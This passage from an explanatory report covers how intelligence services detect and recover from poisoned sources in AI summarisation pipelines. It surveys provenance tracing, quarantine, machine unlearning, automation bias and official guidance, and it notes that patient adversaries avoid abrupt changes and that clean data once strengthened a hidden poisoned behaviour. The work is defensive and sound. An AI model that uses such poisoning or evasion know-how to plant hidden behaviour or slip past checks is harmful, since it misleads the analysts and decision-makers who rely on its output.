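If someone phones the regional newspaper and nobody there has heard of the correspondent, the team has good reason to act before it knows whether the report is false.

The team first quarantines the root, so that retrieval stops returning any report that depends on it. The reports stay in a separate store because the team needs them as evidence and may have to restore them. The team should also check the newspaper's other articles, since an outlet that invented one correspondent may have invented more. A quarantine needs a review date, because otherwise an adversary could permanently remove an honest source by casting doubt on it once.

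Next, the team finds every summary that used the root, including those that drew on it through other summaries. This is quick if each summary carries a list of its roots. Without such lists, the team can use tools that estimate where an answer came from, though estimates are a weak substitute for records. Dahal and Xiong mention ContextCite, which traces a model's statements to parts of the text it read, and RAGOrigin, which estimates which stored texts caused a misleading answer.

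The team then reruns those summaries without the root, starting with the ones that people are about to act on.

Everyone who received an affected summary should hear about it, including partner services. Otherwise they may go on using it, as US analysts did with the fabricator's report on Iraq. A short notice is enough if it gives the old and new answers:

> Tuesday's estimate of a 27% chance that the battery is at the port relied partly on a newspaper report whose author the team cannot trace. Without that report, the estimate is 11%, or 3% if the partner's informant relied on the same report. The team has asked the partner service whether the informant did and will send an update.

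The notice should go only to people who need it, because an adversary who learns that a false source has failed will switch to another. The service may prefer to keep collecting from the suspect newspaper and quarantine the articles, since whatever the adversary plants there is a clue to what it wants the service to believe.

Recovery is harder if the team has used the poisoned reports to fine-tune a model, because deleting them from the store doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Hershkovitz describes "machine unlearning", which tries to remove particular material from a trained model, as promising but of limited reliability at present. A team that keeps earlier versions of its models can go back to one trained before the reports arrived, but this also discards whatever else the model has learned since.

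### Collection the adversary is unlikely to control

Removing a bad report leaves the analyst with less evidence, so the last step is to collect more. For the port, the analyst could get a second satellite image. If it also showed no launchers, had the same likelihood ratio of 1/8, and failed independently of the first, the original estimate would fall from 27% to 4%. But the two images are not fully independent, because both would miss launchers under a warehouse roof.

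Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an essay in the CIA's journal, that human sources may become more valuable for this kind of check. He imagines a country that hides each important phone call among ten convincing fakes. An intelligence service that intercepts the calls can hear them all but can't tell which are real. An agent inside the government might know that a call took place without knowing what was said, so combining the two sources could let the service identify the real conversation.

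If there are ten fakes for every genuine call, an intercepted call has about a 9% chance of being genuine. If the agent classifies both kinds correctly 90% of the time, a call he identifies as genuine has about a 47% chance of being so. That is a large improvement, but the call is still slightly more likely to be fake.

Mulligan also recommends old methods of passing messages, such as brief meetings and dead drops (hidden places where an agent leaves material for an officer to collect). Like a digital signature, these give the officer confidence that a message came from the agent and not from software imitating him. As Mulligan points out, the agent can still lie or be mistaken.

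AI also makes it easier for agents to lie, though Curveball did so without it. An agent who has lost his access could give a language model his colleagues' names and his own past reports, and have it write plausible new reports. He could also use AI to fake photographs and documents, which Mulligan says previously required the help of an intelligence agency.

Intelligence services may also use AI to check whether their agents are lying. Mulligan cites a model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects worse results in the field. Even at that accuracy, if 2% of agents were lying and the model misjudged 2% of liars and 2% of honest agents, half of the agents it flagged would be honest.

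Cameras, drones and face recognition are making secret meetings more dangerous, and Mulligan accepts that human sources will be worth less overall if fewer people have access to important information. The essay is a former practitioner's argument and contains no measurements of how often human sources expose machine-made deception. It makes a good case for having some human sources an adversary can't easily reach, but not for trusting a source because he is human. For the port, a dockworker the service found on its own would be a better check than a second informant introduced by the first.

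### When a fluent summary is wrong

The response depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. No public experiment seems to have measured how often intelligence analysts accept a false machine-written summary, or how they behave once they suspect poisoning. Hershkovitz lists the second question as a research priority.

The nearest evidence from analysts is the SmartBook study, during which checking declined, but the study doesn't show how many errors got through as a result. In older research on pilots and other operators, people with a usually reliable automated aid tended to miss problems it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it. This pattern is called *automation bias*. Analysts have more time than pilots, but they often lack an instrument that shows the right answer.

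Trusting a system too little is also harmful. Hershkovitz warns that if analysts and commanders can't tell whether its output reflects reality or manipulation, their work slows down and the adversary gains the initiative. An adversary might get some of this benefit just by claiming to have poisoned the system.

Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI outputs are plausible but unreliable. A service could run one in the closed copy of its pipeline. Some analysts would get only the original reports, while others would also get summaries, without being told what share of them were wrong. The service would record how often analysts accepted wrong summaries, how often they rejected right ones and whether they opened the sources. It needs both error rates, as it does when testing a filter. The exercise should last for weeks, because analysts who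 check carefully for one afternoon may not do so in the third month.

### What official guidance covers

Three documents show what governments and their advisers currently expect. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies jointly advise organisations that use AI. ICD 505 binds US intelligence agencies. Hershkovitz's primer for INSS, a think tank, offers recommendations and was written with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry.

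| | NSA and partners | ODNI | Hershkovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of data | A signed record of changes that nobody can secretly edit | Traceable inputs and outputs, as far as practicable | Provenance controls from the creation of datasets and models onwards |
| Testing | Adversarial tests, then continuous monitoring | Continuing or regular tests for unexpected changes in performance | Attack exercises and wargames that include analysts |
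| Suspected problems | Removal of bad data, and an audit if the database fails its checks | A process for handling inaccurate outputs | Procedures for working under uncertainty |

NSA and its partners give the most practical detail, mainly about training data. Some training datasets are lists of web links, and anyone who buys an expired address on the list can change the content at those links, in one case for as little as $60. The agencies recommend storing a hash of the original file so that later users can detect the change. A service that archives links to public reports could use the same check.

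Some of their other advice doesn't suit intelligence work. They tell organisations not to store suspicious data, but an intelligence service needs to keep planted reports so it can trace what they affected. They also suggest that developers trust material from web crawls only when it appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. The operators of the Pravda network already publish on many sites, so the rule would be safer if it counted original sources instead of websites.

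The agencies suggest that abrupt changes are more likely to be attacks and slow ones more likely to be *data drift*, the gradual change in a system's inputs over time. But a patient adversary can avoid abrupt changes, and the classifier that Shafee and colleagues retrained on fake posts got worse only slowly at first. The agencies also recommend adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned data, but in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data strengthened the hidden behaviour.

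The agencies acknowledge that they can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering malicious training data. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) similarly concludes that ordinary measures such as access controls and encryption would deal with many of the risks to AI data, but that poisoned training data needs filtering that existing standards don't cover well.

ICD 505 is more useful once a summary leaves the pipeline. Unless security prevents it, agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark. Staff must be able to challenge and reject what the AI recommends. An agency must also give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could seriously affect another agency's work, which could help when a new summariser responds differently to source ratings. But a watermark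 doesn't identify the original sources behind a summary, and the directive's policy section sets no error limits and doesn't require testing with planted reports.

ICD 505 told agencies to base their risk management on a 2024 presidential memorandum. President Trump has since rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. ODNI's list of directives still included ICD 505 after the change. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, federal law also still requires policies on testing intelligence AI for attacks, and secure places to do the testing.

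The new memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" is broad enough to include detecting a poisoning attack and recovering from it, but none of its orders uses the term. The memorandum calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and develop baseline security practices. That deadline fell in early October 2026, and some of the testing methods may remain classified.
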